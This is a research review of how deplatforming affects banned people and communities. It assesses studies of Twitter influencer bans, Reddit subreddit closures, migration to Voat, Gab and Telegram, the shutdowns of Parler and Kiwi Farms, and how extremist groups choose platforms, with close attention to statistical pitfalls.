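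The effect on the men's ideas was much less consistent. Jhaver and colleagues tracked 20 phrases and hashtags associated with the three, and use of most of them declined. Use of #pizzagate, the label for a false story about a child-abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, fell by an estimated 48 per cent, while use of #chemtrails rose by 6 per cent. Some of these estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Average daily use of #followthewhiterabbit, a hashtag popular with conspiracy theorists, dropped from 125 tweets to 41, yet the estimated effect of the ban is a 73 per cent increase. In the model, the drop is part of a longer decline, and use after the ban was higher than that decline would predict.

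Jhaver and colleagues also looked at the men's most active supporters. The typical supporter posted between 9 and 19 per cent less after the ban, depending on the influencer, and the tweets became slightly less toxic. Across the paper's three groups, 2,841 of the 9,066 supporters, or 31 per cent, posted significantly more afterwards, while 43 per cent posted significantly less. The paper describes those who posted more as "a small set", but nearly a third is not small. People's posting habits change over a year anyway, so the ban may not have caused all of either shift.

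Jones's audience may have moved to his website, which tweets would not reveal. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and three others measured Google searches for banned influencers and views of their Wikipedia pages, which capture interest wherever the person is now posting. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* covers 165 bans of 101 people from 2016 to 2021 and compares each banned influencer with others whom platforms banned later. Attention jumped in the month of the ban and then declined steadily. After 12 months, Google searches were 63 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been (confidence interval 46 to 75 per cent), and Wikipedia views were 43 per cent lower (24 to 57 per cent).

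Bans usually follow a scandal, which can itself affect how much attention a person gets. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors argue that scandals only ever raise attention, so a ban must reduce it by at least as much as they estimate. That is probably right for most cases in the first few months, but a scandal can also end a career. Yiannopoulos lost his job at Breitbart News over remarks about sex between adults and teenage boys, and an influencer who loses a job like that may get less attention whether or not any platform bans him.

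The team based most of its policy advice on the finding that temporary bans reduced attention about as much as permanent ones. It speculates that influencers who get their accounts back behave more carefully to avoid a second ban. But the evidence for equal effects is weak. On Google, the interval for the difference runs from 46 per cent less attention after a temporary ban to 135 per cent more, so temporary bans might be much more or much less effective than permanent ones.

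Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors also suggest that bans work best at reducing attention from people who come across a banned figure by chance. They contrast their result with the shutdown of Parler, whose users had sought the site out and were just as active on fringe sites afterwards. But their measures, Google searches and Wikipedia page views, are better at picking up chance attention than devotion, because someone who listens to Jones every day doesn't need to search for him or look him up.

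### Twitter after the Capitol attack

After the Capitol attack in January 2021, Twitter removed a number of accounts, including that of Trump, who was still president. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, McCabe and colleagues studied how the removals affected misinformation. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, they used a panel of 599,686 American users who had posted at least one link during the 2020 election cycle. Twitter removed 1,361 of them, or about one in 440.

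Misinformation on Twitter fell after the removals. The worst offenders were gone, and users who had followed the removed accounts also tended to share less misinformation afterwards, according to Buntain and Snegovaya's summary of the paper. The number of panel members sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement devoted to Trump, dropped from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks. That drop includes QAnon supporters whom Twitter removed, so it overstates how many people changed their behaviour.

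The effect of the bans in those weeks is hard to isolate because the attack itself discredited some of the claims about a stolen election, and those claims had less purpose once Joe Biden took office on 20 January. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of vaccine posts, gives some idea of how long the effect lasted. It reports that content from the community of right-wing leaders that had included Trump's account fell sharply and later partly recovered.

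Buntain and Snegovaya collected 2.9 million tweets from 1,778 Twitter users on both sides of politics. They had surveyed these people around the 2020 election, before anyone knew there would be a purge. Immediately after the purge, the news these users shared became more partisan, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*. Over the following year it drifted back towards the centre. Similar Reddit accounts became less extreme straight after the attack, but their longer-term trend did not change.

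The pattern resembles the one Thomas and Wahedi found among the closest followers on Facebook, with a sharp reaction first and a decline later. But the decline could also be due to users leaving. By April 2022, 443 of the 1,778 accounts were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely to have left. If the most partisan conservatives left, the average would move towards the centre even if nobody's views had changed. Buntain and Snegovaya say it is unclear how much departures explain their results.

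### Accounts that returned to X

If banning people reduces their reach, letting them back should restore some of it. Elon Musk made it possible to test this after he bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, in October 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that he announced a "general amnesty" for most suspended accounts on 24 November, after 72 per cent of voters in a poll on his own account supported one. X later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had reinstated 6,103 Australian accounts, according to the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *"Free Speech" Selectively Enforced on X*. City St George's (2023), a London university, estimated that about a third of the banned users in one of its studies were active on X again.

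Hateful posting rose sharply around the time of Musk's takeover. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found that among users who posted hateful tweets, the hateful share of their posts quadrupled immediately after the takeover. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that retweets of contentious accounts rose by 70 per cent in the following month, compared with 28 per cent for a set of other accounts. Neither result is strong evidence about the effects of reinstatement, because both studies cover periods that were almost over when the amnesty began. The increases therefore came mainly from people who had never left or whom Musk had let back individually.

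Later data have a different problem. In *What Are the Politics of a Platform?*, Stray (2026) considers a study by Hickey and colleagues the best available evidence. It runs to June 2023 and finds about 50 per cent more hateful posts after the takeover and 70 per cent more likes on them. But hateful posting had started to rise before Musk changed any rules, and its largest peak probably came from a boycott of Bud Light beer over an advertisement with a transgender influencer. Musk had also made penalties much milder for everyone. X suspended 104,565 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024.

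The reach of hateful posts may not have risen as much as their number, since X says it now limits how many people see them instead of deleting them. Sprinklr, an analytics company, found that toxic posts containing slurs got a third as many views as other posts in early 2023. Stray thinks both sides could be right, with more hateful posts but fewer views of each. The likes that Hickey and colleagues counted are evidence against a drop in views per post, but X has not published the data needed to settle the question.

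Britain First's leader, Golding, whom Twitter banned in December 2017, is among those who have returned. In 2019 he had around 15,000 followers on Gab. Byline Times' *A Year Since the UK Riots* (2025) describes research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, on Golding and five other far-right or extremist figures active on X. The group reported that figures whom Musk had reinstated were getting millions of views a day. It also used an AI model to search for violent replies to the six accounts' posts over a year and found 4,379, including 1,280 under Golding's posts. Those replies averaged fewer than 90 views each. The views on the figures' own posts are better evidence that returning leaders can regain a mass audience, although they don't show how large an audience the leaders would have had without a ban.

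YouTube offers a cleaner test, but of a rule about content rather than the removal of people. In June 2023 it stopped removing videos that denied the result of the 2020 election. *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact* (Pisharody, Norton and colleagues, 2025) looked for a response on YouTube, Facebook, Google and conspiracy groups on Telegram, using three statistical methods, and found no short-term increase in the supply of such material or the demand for it. The paper concludes that lifting a ban has little immediate effect once the banned material has become marginal. This would suggest that some of a ban's effect outlasts the ban. But interest in the 2020 election had also had more than two years to fade, whereas a figure like Golding can comment on whatever is in the news.

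Researchers could test reinstatement on X much as Thomas and Wahedi tested removal. Musk let some accounts back before the amnesty and others during it, so researchers could use the audiences of accounts that returned later as a comparison group for the audiences of those that returned first. The data would be hard to get, because X has closed the free access that academics used to have, and Stray puts the price of a large sample of posts with view counts at $42,000 a month or more.

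## Reddit's bans of whole communities

Reddit consists of discussion forums called subreddits, which users set up and moderate. When Reddit bans a subreddit, its members keep their accounts. Researchers can therefore watch what members do afterward, which they can't do with a suspended Twitter user. Reddit can also quarantine a subreddit, a milder measure that hides it from search results and warns visitors before they enter.

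### The bans of 2015

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers ridiculed pictures of overweight people. That August it closed r/CoonTown, which had over 20,000 subscribers and was devoted to violent racism against Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tracked everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum, 22,211 people in the first and 3,347 in the second. They paired each member with a user of similar subreddits whose account was about as old, active and popular.

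After the bans, 21 per cent of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 per cent of the matched users. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. The ban therefore explains about half of the departures from r/fatpeoplehate and a fifth of those from r/CoonTown. Members who stayed posted about as much as their matched users did.

To measure hate speech, the team compiled lists of hateful words typical of each forum. The gap between how often members and their matches used these words shrank by 91 per cent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 per cent for r/CoonTown. Much of that fall was automatic, because the earlier figures include posts in the banned forums, where members had used most of the words. The lists also can't detect someone who switched to different insults.

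The members' behaviour in other subreddits is more informative. The team found 1,201 subreddits where people from r/fatpeoplehate had at least doubled their posting, and 275 for r/CoonTown. Neither the arrivals nor the regulars there used significantly more of the hateful words than before. Reddit banned copycat forums such as r/fatpeoplehate1, or they died out within weeks.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that the bans worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful. They found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with very little moderation.

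### How departures distort averages

Most later studies use software that scores a post's toxicity, meaning how rude or abusive it is. A community's average toxicity can change a great deal without any member behaving differently. Suppose a forum has 100 members who each post ten times a week. Eighty are mild, and 5 per cent of their posts are toxic. The other twenty are committed, and 30 per cent of their posts are toxic. After a ban, 10 mild members and 15 committed ones move to a new site, the rest scatter across the old platform, and everyone keeps posting as before.

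| | Members | Posts a week | Toxic posts | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum before the ban | 80 mild, 20 committed | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| New site | 10 mild, 15 committed | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Old platform | 70 mild, 5 committed | 750 | 50 | 6.7% |

Someone who studied only the new site would wrongly conclude that the ban had made people twice as toxic, and someone who studied only Reddit would wrongly conclude that it had improved them.

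This is a realistic worry, because the people who move differ from those who stay. In *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) studied members of r/fatpeoplehate and r/The_Donald, Reddit's largest pro-Trump forum. Members were more likely to start posting on the new site if they had been more toxic on Reddit, and also if they had taken part in fewer other subreddits.

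The remedy is to compare each person with their own earlier behaviour. Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Great Ban* for people who stayed on Reddit after a mass ban in 2020. Two studies followed people who moved to other sites by looking for identical usernames on Reddit and the new site: *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) and *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023). Chandrasekharan and colleagues also worked from a fixed list of accounts, though they acknowledge that departures complicate their comparison.

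People who keep their username on a new site are probably among the most enthusiastic members, so results based on matching usernames describe a movement's core better than its periphery.

### The mass ban of 2020

On 29 June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum. Cima and colleagues tracked 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular of these for seven months before the ban and seven months after. They compared only what these people wrote elsewhere on Reddit, so closing the forums would not by itself lower the figures.

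In the seven months after the ban, 15.6 per cent of the banned forums' members posted nothing on Reddit. A follow-up study, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), added a comparison group of about 17,000 people from three large general forums, and only 1.8 per cent of them left. The comparison also suggests that the ban caused little of the fall in members' activity elsewhere on Reddit. They wrote 32 per cent fewer comments there after the ban, but the comparison group, whose forums were not banned, also wrote 28 per cent fewer.

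Members who stayed became slightly less toxic. Their average toxicity fell from 0.147 to 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference-in-differences estimate of the ban's effect is a 4.1 per cent reduction. The first study, which used medians and had no comparison group, found a reduction of 6.6 per cent. Members who left had averaged 0.167. If departures were ignored, average toxicity would appear to fall from about 0.150 to 0.141, but a third of that drop would be due to more toxic members leaving.

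The 4 per cent reduction reported for 2020 is not directly comparable with the 81 and 91 per cent reported for 2015, because the studies measured different things. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted the banned forums' own vocabulary and included posts in those forums, whereas Cima's team scored abuse of all kinds and left those posts out. The 2020 figure is the better guide to whether people changed how they treated others.

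About 5 per cent of the users who stayed rose by more than 0.1 on the toxicity scale, an increase equal to about 70 per cent of the group's average. Cima's team calls these users resentful, much as the closest followers on Facebook seemed to be at first. The ban probably did not provoke all of them, because some people's toxicity swings from one half-year to the next anyway, and individual scores also spread out in the comparison group, though by less. Most of the users whose toxicity rose sharply did not post much more or attract much more response than before.

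The comparison group is imperfect because users of r/AskReddit were milder to begin with and had never joined a forum that Reddit wanted to close. The timing is also a problem for r/The_Donald. Its members had already lost the use of their forum in February, so the months "before the ban" include four months after the disruption had started.

### The_Donald and Incels on their own sites

On 26 February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting there. The moderators had already built a replacement, thedonald.win, and advertised it at the top of the forum. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believe their looks doom them to rejection by women. A core member quickly set up incels.co.

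Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used more than 6 million posts to compare the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. They had no comparison group, so they fitted one trend line to the period before the move and another to the period after, and measured the jump between the two. They left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when activity was erratic.

| Jump at the move, relative to the earlier daily average | The_Donald | Incels |
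|---|---|---|
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

The falls in Incels users and newcomers exceed 100 per cent because they are measured against the forum's earlier daily average. The forum had been growing quickly, so by the time of the ban its daily numbers were well above that average and could fall by more than the average itself.

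Posts per user rose because the more active members were the ones who moved, not because the bans spurred them to post more. The researchers matched 8,651 usernames between r/The_Donald and its new site. These members had averaged 127 posts each in their last 120 days on Reddit, compared with 37 for all users of the forum. After the move, the typical matched member posted about 43 per cent less. For the 286 matched members of r/Incels, the drop was about 31 per cent.

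Toxicity did rise within individuals in one of the two communities. Among the matched members of r/The_Donald, the share of toxic posts rose by about a third. Their use of words like "we", which the researchers treat as a sign of identifying with the group, rose by 20 per cent. The matched Incels' toxicity rose by 10 per cent, which could be chance in such a small sample. Both toxicity figures cover only people with at least one toxic post in each period, so they omit anyone who started or stopped being toxic.

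The figures for r/The_Donald imply that a typical matched member wrote roughly a quarter fewer toxic posts than before, because the fall in posting outweighed the rise in toxicity. People browsing Reddit no longer come across those posts, but a larger share of what regulars on thedonald.win see is toxic.

The increase in toxicity may also have little to do with anger at Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that Reddit's moderation had restrained users, who could write what they liked once they moved to their own site. Outside events are another possible explanation. The increase remains when the researchers exclude the weeks after the killing of George Floyd, but they couldn't exclude the pandemic, which took hold in the United States within weeks of the move.

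Users who join a banned community's new site can bring some of the harm back to Reddit. Russo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people who joined thedonald.win and kept posting on Reddit became more toxic on Reddit too.

### Members who went to a recovery forum

A ban could also give wavering members a reason to leave a movement. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues tested this in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025). They studied r/exredpill, a subreddit for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a cluster of online anti-feminist movements. Reddit banned two large manosphere forums, r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW ("Men Going Their Own Way") in 2021. The researchers used 48 subreddits with similar users, such as r/cigars and r/mancave, to estimate how busy r/exredpill would have been without the bans.

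After the first ban, activity on r/exredpill was 88 per cent higher than predicted, and the number of newcomers rose by 174 per cent. After the second, activity was 65 per cent higher than predicted, and the number of newcomers rose by 32 per cent. Two of the researchers read 200 comments by newcomers and former members of the banned forums, and found that 94 per cent of the comments contained no attacks or manosphere advocacy.

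Far fewer people demonstrably moved from a banned forum to the recovery forum, r/exredpill. The bans led an estimated 46 additional people from r/Braincels and 21 from r/MGTOW to move, out of about 50,000 and 123,000 users in the data. That is fewer than one in 1,000 for r/Braincels and about one in 6,000 for r/MGTOW. The researchers note that their count is a minimum, because it misses people who only read the forum, opened a new account or left the movement without asking anyone for help. Some of the other newcomers may have been former members whom the count missed, but others may have heard about r/exredpill because the bans were in the news.

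Quarantines had no clear effect. Russo and colleagues found 25 per cent more arrivals from r/Braincels and r/TheRedPill after one quarantine, but discounted this because they had run several tests and one was likely to look significant by chance. They were less strict with the bans. They report a p-value of 0.003 in one place and 0.032 in another for the rise in activity after the r/Braincels ban, and the second would fail the threshold they applied to quarantines.

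Bans seem to bring some people to a recovery forum, but very few of them can be traced to the banned groups. The study doesn't show how many gave up their old beliefs permanently.

### The effect on Voat's ordinary users

Banned members can change the site they move to. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six Voat communities on ordinary subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Average toxicity there doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in mid-2018 and then levelled off. Toxicity in Reddit's r/funny stayed flat over the same years. Averaged over 2014 to 2020, toxicity was 81 per cent higher in Voat's funny-pictures community than in its Reddit counterpart, but only 2 per cent higher in Voat's technology community than in Reddit's.

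The researchers attribute the change to the sheer number of people who arrived after Reddit's bans. Few newcomers became well connected. In most months, fewer than 5 per cent of them had as many contacts as the top tenth of established users, and at first newcomers talked mainly to each other.

This study has the composition problem too, because the team couldn't follow individuals from Reddit and counted everyone who first posted after a ban as a newcomer. Voat's toxicity could have doubled because hostile people arrived, because mild people left or because the regulars changed. The evidence linking the increase to the bans is also weak. When the team looked for the month in which each community's toxicity trend changed, they found dates ranging from 2015 to 2020.

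Regulars on Voat's funny-pictures page saw more abuse, whether or not the composition problem explains the increase. But there weren't many such people. The six communities together settled at 2,000 to 3,000 active users, while r/funny alone averaged about 250,000 a month.

### Why believers moved more completely than mockers

Members of r/fatpeoplehate moved to Voat in 2015, and members of r/GreatAwakening, Reddit's largest QAnon forum, did the same after Reddit banned the forum in September 2018. Monti and colleagues compared the two moves.

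| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Members active in the six months before the ban | 70,739 | 24,569 |
| Joined Voat | 19% | 49% |
| Left Reddit | 20% | 42% |
| Did both | 4% | 20% |
| Toxic share of matched members' posts, Reddit then Voat | 25%, then 35% | 28%, then 36% |
| Links between matched members that reappeared on Voat | 9.4% | 16.7% |

The numbers joining Voat are estimates. The team counted how many more new users than usual joined the matching Voat community over six months, and assumed that the extra users came from Reddit. Some of the QAnon arrivals may have come from elsewhere. The last two rows are more reliable because they are based on people with the same username on both sites, 2,596 from r/fatpeoplehate and 1,315 from r/GreatAwakening.

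Members of r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon community, and r/fatpeoplehate posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, and both groups became more toxic there by similar amounts. But the QAnon group rebuilt more of its social network. Monti and colleagues counted two members as linked if they had commented on the same post. The overlap between r/GreatAwakening's links on Reddit and on Voat was far greater than chance would produce, while the overlap for r/fatpeoplehate was about what one would expect if members had picked posts at random. QAnon members who left Reddit altogether posted more on Voat than those who used both sites, at 11.3 messages a month compared with 7.0.

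Monti and colleagues explain this by what the members shared. QAnon followers needed one another because they had a story that was part of their identity and a large body of claims to study together, whereas jeering at fat people was a casual activity. The members' later activity on Reddit fits this explanation. Of the QAnon members who stayed on Reddit, 70 per cent posted in r/The_Donald after the ban and 38 per cent in r/conspiracy. Only 6 per cent of the r/fatpeoplehate members who stayed took part in a forum on a similar subject.

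Another possible explanation is the state of Voat at the time of each ban. Tomašević and colleagues stress that Voat was tiny in June 2015 and that the rush of new users crashed its servers. Someone from r/fatpeoplehate who tried it in the first week may have found an error page. By 2018 Voat was larger and already had several QAnon communities, so QAnon followers who went there found people they agreed with. With only two communities, banned in different years, nobody can separate the effect of a community's subject from the effect of Voat's condition.

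r/CoonTown provides a partial check, because Reddit banned it within two months of r/fatpeoplehate. According to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, most of its members who stayed on Reddit moved to subreddits where racism was common, while most of r/fatpeoplehate's moved to forums about video games, television or joke insults. Voat's condition can't explain that difference. It suggests that what matters is whether members share a belief or only a pastime, and a conspiracy theory is one kind of belief. Believers need other believers to talk to, but someone who came to laugh at strangers can find something else to do.

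## Parler, Kiwi Farms and where banned groups go next

A community that loses its place on Reddit can set up its own website, as r/The_Donald did, but the site still depends on other companies. Squire lists registrars, which supply domain names; hosts, which store the site's files; and security firms, which protect it from floods of fake traffic (denial-of-service attacks) that can knock it offline. A phone app also needs a place in Apple's or Google's store. If one of these companies drops a site, the owner has to find a replacement or close.

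### Where Parler's users went

Parler had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. In a separate study from the one on r/The_Donald and r/Incels, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used two panels of Americans, one of 76,677 desktop users and one of 36,028 mobile users. The research company Nielsen pays these people to let it track their internet use. The panels record visits as well as posts, so they include people who only read.

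While Parler was offline, use of ten other fringe sites, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram, rose so much that total fringe use was higher than before the shutdown. The Capitol attack may have contributed to this increase by drawing in people who had never used Parler, so the increase doesn't prove that the shutdown backfired. The researchers therefore compared 344 panel members who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had spent that long on other fringe sites but not on Parler.

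| Effect of the shutdown on the chance of visiting on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

The shutdown clearly moved people from Parler to its competitors, but it is less certain that their total use stayed the same. The margins of error on the first two rows are three to six points, so the study could have missed a modest fall in the total. The study also counts a day with one short visit the same as a day with hours of use.

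The study is also limited because it selected Parler users by their activity in December. On phones, the share of the panel using Parler on a given day rose from 1.5 per cent in the week after the election to 3.5 per cent after the Capitol attack, so many of the people who lost Parler in January had probably only just started using it. These new users would likely be the quickest to drift away, but the estimate leaves out most of them.

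Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and Tucker (2022), in *Content Moderation at the Infrastructure Layer*, used phone records to track where Parler's users went over a longer period. A large fraction did not move to any alternative platform. Most fringe sites had only a brief surge, and the lasting movement was to Telegram. Those who moved there had mostly been heavy users of Parler and partisan media, and they saw more misinformation on Telegram than they had before. According to The Regulatory Review, Telegram users who had never been on Parler also began to see more misinformation.

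The two studies can be reconciled because they use different measures. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured average daily visits over six weeks among people who were already using Parler in December. A minority who visit Telegram every day can keep that average from falling while many others leave. Agarwal and colleagues counted how many people moved, which is a better guide to what happened to the periphery. Parler never regained its former user base, although it also came back with stricter rules, which may have put some people off.

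When a site bans a leader, followers have less reason to move than when the whole site closes. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, tracked the browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users. Their Twitter use did not change immediately after the site banned Trump, and declined only slightly over time. However, Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, found that many users told their followers on mainstream sites that they would be joining an alternative one.

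### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender, disabled or autistic people, and some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more, and armed police went to her home. She responded by campaigning on Twitter for the security firm Cloudflare to stop protecting the forum from denial-of-service attacks.

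On 31 August Cloudflare defended its policy of protecting sites regardless of what they published. Three days later it dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an immediate threat to human life. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, took over but withdrew within two days, and a third firm, DiamWall, withdrew on 15 September. In October several of the world's largest network operators began blocking traffic to the site. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another week in October.

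*No Easy Way Out*, by Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, calls the action against Kiwi Farms probably the industry's most extensive effort against a single site. The three researchers had been collecting the forum's public posts for years and had its entire history since 2013. Publicity at first drew people to the forum. When Cloudflare dropped it, Google searches for it jumped sevenfold and visits rose by about half, but only for a few days. By the end of 2022, its posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half.

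Members moved to the forum's Telegram channels while it was down and returned when it came back. Posting on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly. Members therefore probably did not move there in large numbers, and a general decline in such forums is unlikely to explain the fall at Kiwi Farms.

Before the disruption, 5,159 core users had written about 80 per cent of all posts, and 52,430 casual users had written the rest. About half of the core users posted again after Cloudflare acted, compared with 13 per cent of casual users. The researchers conclude that the other casual users left.

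The 87 per cent figure overstates the campaign's effect. The 52,430 casual users include all those who had posted since 2013, so someone who wrote twice in 2015 and lost interest counts as having left in 2022. The core users were counted the same way, and many of them must also have stopped earlier, so the share of active core users who stayed was probably higher than 50 per cent. The halving of daily activity is a much better measure of the campaign's effect. Most of that drop came from people leaving, since those who stayed posted almost as often as before.

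The disruption also brought in about 1,500 new users. Their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual for the first two weeks, then their toxicity fell to the level of longtime members' posts.

The forum outlasted the campaign against it. Nearly 900 tweets used the campaign's hashtag on its busiest day, but within weeks the daily number was close to zero. The activist declared Kiwi Farms dead and said she was moving on to another campaign, but the forum came back on 27 September.

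Loss of interest does not fully explain the recovery, because the network operators blocked the forum in October, after the campaign had faded. The owner's skill and persistence probably mattered more. He built his own protection against attacks, set up his own hosting company and found other routes for the traffic. He had also publicly condemned the worst crimes committed through the forum, which made him hard to prosecute. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson think such takedowns will rarely succeed unless someone can stop the person who maintains the site, for example by arresting him. After their study ended, the forum spent part of 2023 mainly on the dark web, which requires special software to reach, before returning to an ordinary address.

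The three researchers also doubted that a regulator could do better, since it would have to go to court before each step while the owner could respond within hours. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has since faced a more basic challenge from Kiwi Farms and the image forum 4chan, which sued it in a US federal court in August 2025. Their grounds included the claim that orders sent by email have no legal effect in the United States, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* (2026). The two sides were still filing arguments in January 2026.

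### Surprise and cost in four hosting cases

Squire's report for the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, covers four extremist operations that stayed online after losing an important service. They are a neo-Nazi blog, the site that replaced r/The_Donald, the white nationalist Nicholas Fuentes's video show, and 8chan, an anonymous forum where three mass shooters posted manifestos in 2019.

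| Case | What it lost | Chance to prepare | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Stormer | Its domain name in 2017, and more than a dozen others later | None at first | On one ranking, a quarter or less of its former level within months |
| 8chan, 2015 | Its domain name | Could redirect visitors to the new address | Former ranking within a month |
| 8chan, 2019 | Its domain name and attack protection | None, and no redirect | Back after three months as 8kun, which never matched its old ranking |
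| TheDonald | Its Reddit forum in 2020, then its own site in 2021 | Months of warnings from Reddit | About a fifth of its Reddit audience, but little further loss in 2021 |
| Fuentes | YouTube in 2020, then the streaming service DLive in 2021 | Expected it | Thousands of nightly viewers instead of tens of thousands |

Squire concludes that removals work best when they are persistent, come without warning and leave the owner with only expensive replacements. The Kiwi Farms case supports the point about warnings. In 2021 the site's registrar gave it 14 days to find another registrar, and activity on the site did not fall.

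The two 8chan cases suggest why a warning helps a banned group. In 2015 the owner persuaded the registrar to redirect visitors to the new address. An owner with time to prepare can tell people where to go, as r/The_Donald's moderators did. In 2019 8chan had no such chance, so visitors to the old address found nothing and had to find the site again, much as followers of suspended Islamic State accounts had to do on Twitter.

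Four cases are too few to separate the effect of surprise from the other differences between them. The sites that got no warning had just become notorious because of killings, and several companies dropped them at once. Squire also had no visitor numbers and relied on two public rankings of the million most popular websites, which can disagree. One shows the Daily Stormer's traffic collapsing in 2017, while the other ranks two of its later addresses nearly as high as the original. The Anti-Defamation League also wanted companies to make more of these removals, though Squire does report TheDonald's quick recoveries.

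Fuentes is a useful exception because he expected the bans. He said on his show that he had always known he would lose every platform, yet he still lost most of his audience. Live video is expensive to deliver, and YouTube and DLive had done it for free. He had also received more than $114,000 in donations through DLive in under ten months. After the ban he had to pay for his own streaming system. He later opened it to other banned broadcasters, and by April 2022 more than 60 were using it.

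*On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites* found that hosting companies rarely drop misinformation sites, and that when they do, it is for hateful content rather than false claims. The paper suggests that cutting off a site's income would be more effective than cutting off its hosting.

### How groups choose a platform

In her 2025 book, *Safe Havens for Hate*, Mitts argues that banned groups follow a pattern in choosing where to go next. According to a review by Olaizola Rosenblat, Mitts finds that they look for the best combination of reach and tolerance, not just the most permissive site. Her data cover 114 militant and hate organisations on 67 platforms, with closer studies of the Islamic State, the Proud Boys, QAnon and the Taliban.

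If a banned group's potential audience is the number of users on a platform multiplied by the share of the group's posts that stay up, a middle-sized platform can be the most attractive.

| Platform | Users | Share of posts that stay up | Potential audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and strict | 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| Medium and fairly tolerant | 10 million | 50% | 5 million |
| Small and fully tolerant | 1 million | 100% | 1 million |

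The group does best on the medium platform, where it could reach 5 million people. If that platform adopted the large one's rules, the group's potential audience there would drop to 100,000, and its best option would be the small site, with 1 million. The group would lose most of its potential audience without any change to the small site's rules.

Groups can also use several platforms at once and adapt what they say on each. Mitts says in an interview, *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem* (Wang, 2025), that they organise and mobilise on small, lightly moderated sites while posting more innocuous material on Facebook, X or YouTube to reach the public. On Twitter, for instance, QAnon supporters used the hashtag #SaveTheChildren, which sounds like an ordinary charity appeal. A platform that removes only explicitly extremist material may therefore still host the version that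 appeals most to newcomers.

Mitts was struck by how similarly groups with very different ideologies behaved. She attributes this to the uneven rules they all face. Governments put most pressure on the biggest platforms, which leaves smaller ones free to be lenient. This is plausible, but groups can also copy one another, and similar behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What Twitter users did on Gab after a ban

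Mitts also argues that uneven rules help groups recruit, because people banned from a strict platform arrive resentful on a lenient one, where extremists are ready to recruit them. Her earlier working paper provides some of the evidence. She searched Twitter for the usernames of 93,004 Gab users and found 30,444 matches. Twitter suspended 2,200 of the matching accounts while she was tracking them.

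All 2,200 already had Gab accounts and so were well placed to move, but only 745, about a third, actively posted there during the study. The increases in hateful posting that the paper reports apply to that third.

To attribute those increases to the bans, Mitts has to assume that the exact timing of a suspension was arbitrary. If Twitter tended to suspend people just as they were becoming more extreme, their Gab posts would have become more hateful anyway. She defends the assumption by pointing out that Twitter kept changing its rules. For example, it did not start suspending accounts for promoting QAnon until July 2020. She also found no clear trend in users' hateful tweets in the two months before their suspensions.

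That check accounts for changes in the users but not for outside events. Suspensions came in two large waves, one in late September 2020 and one just after the Capitol attack, and hateful posting on Gab also rose after the attack. For comparison, Mitts randomly assigned imaginary suspension dates to users Twitter hadn't suspended. Unless those dates were concentrated in the same weeks as the real ones, the comparison would not fully remove the effect of the attack.

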